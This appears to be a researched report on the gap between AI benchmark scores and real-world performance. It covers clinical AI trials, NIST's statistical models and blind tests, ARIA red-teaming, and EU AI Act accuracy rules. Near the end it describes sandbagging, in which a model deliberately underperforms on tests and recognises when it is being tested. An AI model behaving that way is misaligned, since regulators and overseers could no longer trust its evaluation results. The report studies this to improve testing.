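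The tool can also do harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used an earlier version. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the officers' final notes. In 118 records, the tool fully removed a risk that had been in the officer's first notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases with that version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be below 0.1%, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

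In the 2025 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 4.2% of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%, and the experts considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In the first month of Penda's earlier study, officers with the tool also left red alerts unresolved, almost as often as officers for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told each officer how they compared with others. Unresolved alerts became much less common, although the underlying model was the same.

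### Three causes of the gap

A system can do worse in use than in a test because it meets a different population, because the real task is different, or because its effect depends on what a person does with it. Separating these causes requires a different comparison for each:

| Cause | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | The same system and task with patients from another place | Epic's model: 0.76–0.83 reported, 0.63 at Michigan |
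| Different task | The same system and cases with another question | Oxford models alone: 95% for conditions, 56% for level of care |
| Person in the loop | The same system and cases, with and without a user | Naming a relevant condition: 95% alone, under 34.5% with participants |

In real cases, the causes often occur together. Epic's model was applied to new patients at Michigan, but it also had to predict sepsis early enough to be useful, which is harder than recognising it once treatment has begun. Coding benchmarks also differ from the real task, since maintainers reject much of the code that passes the tests.

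In the Oxford trial, the main cause of wrong answers depended on the task. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, so most of the loss in accuracy on that task occurred in their conversations with participants. But even with the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, and participants using them were right at least 12 percentage points less often. Dependable advice would therefore require both better conversations and models that judge urgency better.

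Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did slightly better than doctors without one, but worse than the model alone. A clinic that will keep its clinicians needs to know how they perform with and without the tool, as in the Penda studies. The model's score alone doesn't measure this.

This comparison is also the most expensive. A hospital can test a model on its own past records before anyone uses it, but measuring the effect on patients requires a trial. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that their trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions. Their results apply to the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and developers now replace models faster than anyone could run a trial of that size.

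## NIST: blind tests and statistical models of benchmark results

Few people who choose an AI system can first run a trial with thousands of patients, so benchmarks will remain the usual evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, writes voluntary technical standards and guidance for companies. In 2025 and 2026 it published several proposals for learning more from AI tests, including better statistics and secret test data.

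### Ability minus difficulty

NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, also proposes a way to estimate them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use a generalised linear mixed model, a method that is established in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, this gives each AI system an ability a and each question a difficulty d. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

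ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The left side is called the log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the system has a 50% chance. A system with an ability of 1 has these chances:

| Difficulty | Log-odds | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |

The model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed number to estimate, but the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. Once the tester has estimated the abilities and the spread of difficulties, she can calculate a system's generalised accuracy, which is its average accuracy over the whole distribution, including questions that nobody has written. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the system in the table has a generalised accuracy of about 65%. This is below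 its 73% on a question of average difficulty, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The mixed model gave about the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging, but often with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on additional assumptions about the data, and NIST notes that testers can check some of these assumptions.

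### Why generalised accuracy is less certain

Both kinds of accuracy are uncertain because a system might answer the same question differently next time. Generalised accuracy also depends on which questions the test happens to contain.

Let W be the average variance of a system's results on the same question, and B the variance between questions in its chance of being right. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard errors are

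benchmark accuracy: √(W/(nk))

generalised accuracy: √((B + W/k)/n)

For the system with 65% generalised accuracy, W is about 0.140 and B about 0.088. On a test of 200 questions, this gives:

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.1 points |

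Repeated runs can remove all uncertainty about a system's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy), but removing the uncertainty about its accuracy on similar questions (generalised accuracy) requires more questions. Many testers run each question once and estimate the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n, where n is the number of questions. According to NIST, this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

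### Two tasks with the same average

Tasks with similar average scores can also differ in W and B. A set of models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about simple tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is logically valid. NIST found that the models' results on any single question were more consistent in the penguin task. But the penguin questions differed more from one another, so the models tended to get some right repeatedly and others wrong repeatedly.

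The difference matters to someone who runs a system several times and takes the majority answer. If a system has an 83% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and its errors are independent between runs, the majority of five answers will be right 96% of the time. A system that always gets the same 83 out of 100 questions right will still score 83%.

The fitted difficulties show that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

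### A precise estimate from leaked questions

None of these calculations corrects for contamination. The mixed model assumes that the test questions are representative of similar questions elsewhere, which isn't true of leaked questions. The first section described a system that recalls 60% of the answers and solves half of the remaining questions, for a score of 80%. With 1,000 questions, the usual calculation would put its generalised accuracy between about 77.5% and 82.5%, although it would score only 50% on new questions. Using more questions with the same share leaked would narrow the range, but it would still be centred around 80%.

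If every system has memorised a question, the mixed model will classify it as easy. If only one system has memorised many questions, the model will overestimate that system's ability. A weak system that answers several very hard questions correctly might look suspicious, but it might also have special knowledge of the subject. Better statistics therefore help testers only if the systems have not already seen the questions.

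### AITE: who holds the data and who runs the test

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme of blind tests, on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST's road map (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers, such as research laboratories, supply a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI systems, which NIST tests in the order they arrive.

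Developers never get the test data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, any model can take part if it works with the programme's software interface and meets its rules. NIST protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It plans to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks and datasets.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. All of them give the model images and text and require an answer in text:

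- Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. The model sees part of a plot of electrical measurements and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one dot or none.
- In the genome test, the model sees an image of a small region of the human genome and a list of supposed genetic variants. It must decide whether all of them are correct.
- In the public safety test, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency or similar event.

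The evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In the middle of that month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for one system, called "Example Model 1", an open model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
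| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The genome score is worse than guessing. It gives equal weight to two errors, accepting a faulty list and rejecting a correct one. A program that always said "yes" would accept every faulty list and reject no correct ones, for an average error of 0.5.

The quantum dot score may also be worse than that of a program that ignores the image. If NIST averages the squared errors over the three probabilities and each plot has one correct label, a program that always gave each option a probability of one third would score 0.22. This measure has an advantage over plain accuracy because it penalises overconfidence. Under the same assumptions, a model that gave a wrong option a probability of 100% would score 0.67.

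In the public safety test, the score depends on how heavily a missed event is penalised relative to a false alarm. The upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end despite 3,000 trials, perhaps because few of them contain an event. The result from one unnamed example model is weak evidence about leading systems, but it shows that a model can do very badly on specialised images that few developers have reason to train on.

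### What blindness leaves unsolved

A blind test prevents a model from recalling the answers and its developer from using the questions to adjust it, but it does not make the questions representative. If all 641 quantum dot plots came from a few devices, for instance, a model might do well on them and badly on another laboratory's equipment, much as Epic's sepsis model did worse in Michigan. NIST warns against expecting results on its few tasks to match results on new data and tasks.

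Developers can also train their models on the test's format. NIST publishes descriptions of the tasks, so a company could generate thousands of similar plots to train on, as NVIDIA's team generated puzzles to prepare for ARC's hidden sets. A high score would then be weak evidence of general skill with scientific images.

Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can submit many versions and release the one with the best score. Only the genome test has the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggested as protection against such repeated use. But NIST publishes every submitted system's results and names the organisation behind it, so a company can't quietly withdraw its failures, as it could on Chatbot Arena. To limit the remaining risk, NIST could restrict the number of submissions or keep some questions for a final test, as Kaggle does.

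Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away. A public leaderboard may therefore contain mainly systems whose developers were confident of a good result.

In October 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Scale AI presented another test with hidden questions. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. Scale's head of policy said the questions had to be new to the models because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

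Higher accuracy isn't always better on a test whose answers could be misused. The models answered most questions even when they identified a risk of misuse, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Hiding the questions makes the accuracy figure more trustworthy, but the testers had to measure refusals separately.

### Adding attackers and ordinary users

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) includes people in its tests of AI applications. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe the performance of such complex systems (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts, red-teaming has people try to make the application break its rules, and field testing has people use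 it for an ordinary purpose.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot with three everyday tasks that stand in for more serious ones. An application that discussed television series had to avoid revealing the plot, to represent protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions. A travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods. NIST suggested that red-teamers might get it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

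Trained annotators judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. These are its examples for validity and reliability:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
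| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows aren't comparable, because each has a different application and task. Within each row, the fixed prompts alone made A and B look less risky than the tests with people did, and made C look much riskier. The meal planner had eight fixed prompts, several of them awkward, such as a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users probably asked for easier things, which may explain its better result in field testing.

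People's impressions are also an incomplete measure of risk. In the meal planner's field test, the risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on annotators' judgements. Users may have overlooked mistakes that annotators caught, or cared less about them. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators themselves could not decide in 111 cases.

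In the published results, NIST's overall score is the highest of the three level scores, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another. This is sensible for finding risks, but it also makes the overall score sensitive to a handful of prompts, as with the meal planner. NIST plans to add margins of error but hasn't yet, and without them it is hard to tell whether a half-point gap reflects a real difference.

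### Reliability as an objective of its own

In January 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises testers to write down first what they want to measure and how they will use the result. According to the draft, automated benchmarks are best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less suitable for subjective tasks or ones that involve people.

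The draft concentrates on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the group behind the twelve reliability measures, asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective. The researchers note that NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. They want testers to run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, ask agents how confident they are, and record how serious any failures are.

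The main practical disagreement is about repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers consider repetition essential. According to the standard error formulas, ten runs of 200 questions reduce the standard error of generalised accuracy to 2.3 points for the system with 65% accuracy. Asking 2,000 different questions once each takes the same number of answers and reduces it to 1.1 points. A tester who wants only the most precise accuracy figure should therefore use new questions. But single runs can't show whether the system would fail the same questions again, so a tester who needs to know that has to repeat questions, even if this makes the accuracy figure less precise.

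In their comment, the researchers also ask NIST to recommend separating the variation in results between tasks from the variation between runs. The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3 already does this, but NIST would have to connect it to the advice in the other document. The researchers also want the guide to warn that errors in the answer key distort measures of reliability. When they removed faulty tasks from tau-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

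Finally, the researchers want published results to state whether a system will work alone or with a person checking it. Their proposals would make testing more expensive, and the measures they recommend are their own. Repeated runs and published transcripts would be useful even if NIST adopted none of those measures.

NIST appears not to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by late November 2026, although it may yet publish one under another number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new comment period on 24 November for draft SP 2400-801, which is about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), another draft, NIST AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests and was open for comment until 6 October.

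Other testers already use the unfinished guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published an evaluation guide in July 2026 that does not cover agent reliability and refers readers to AI 800-2 and the Princeton group's paper.

### Unclear definitions and faulty questions

Better statistics and secret data can't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues at Oxford reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that roughly half test abstract qualities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. A precise estimate of generalised accuracy is of little use if nobody can say which wider set of questions counts as "reasoning". They also found that 38% of the benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training. They turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark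 designers.

The questions themselves may be faulty too, and checking all of them by hand is slow. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how a Stanford team led by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong uses models' past answers to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each of these questions, and people make the final decision. In one example of a fault, a benchmark accepted "$5" as an answer but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

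Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions flagged for review had a demonstrable flaw, so reviewers would waste little time on sound questions. This percentage does not measure how many faulty questions the method misses. The method would probably miss an incorrect answer in the key if most models make the same mistake. It is also not designed to find leaked questions, because models do unusually well on them.

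Correcting a benchmark can change its rankings substantially. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark. This is a selected example, and corrections to FrontierMath left its rankings broadly similar. Stanford HAI also reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks may be invalid, which is different from the share of faulty questions within a benchmark. Koyejo says that benchmark developers mostly agree that measurement needs to improve but are often reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

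### Accuracy as a legal requirement

Benchmark results may soon help determine whether a product is lawful in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their use. The law therefore treats accuracy and robustness as separate requirements, much as the Princeton researchers want NIST to do. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the law sets no minimum score.

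In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research service expect benchmarks to inform these requirements under Article 15(2). They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The problems they found include poor documentation, gaming, and the habit of testing a system once without considering how people will use it. Because they looked specifically for criticism, their review can't show how common these problems are.

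They also describe "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The AI Act gives some developers a reason to want this, since benchmarks can help decide whether a general-purpose model is classed as a "systemic risk" and faces stricter rules. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent it, because a model could still recognise that it was being tested.

Regulators have more time than they first planned to settle on suitable tests. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).
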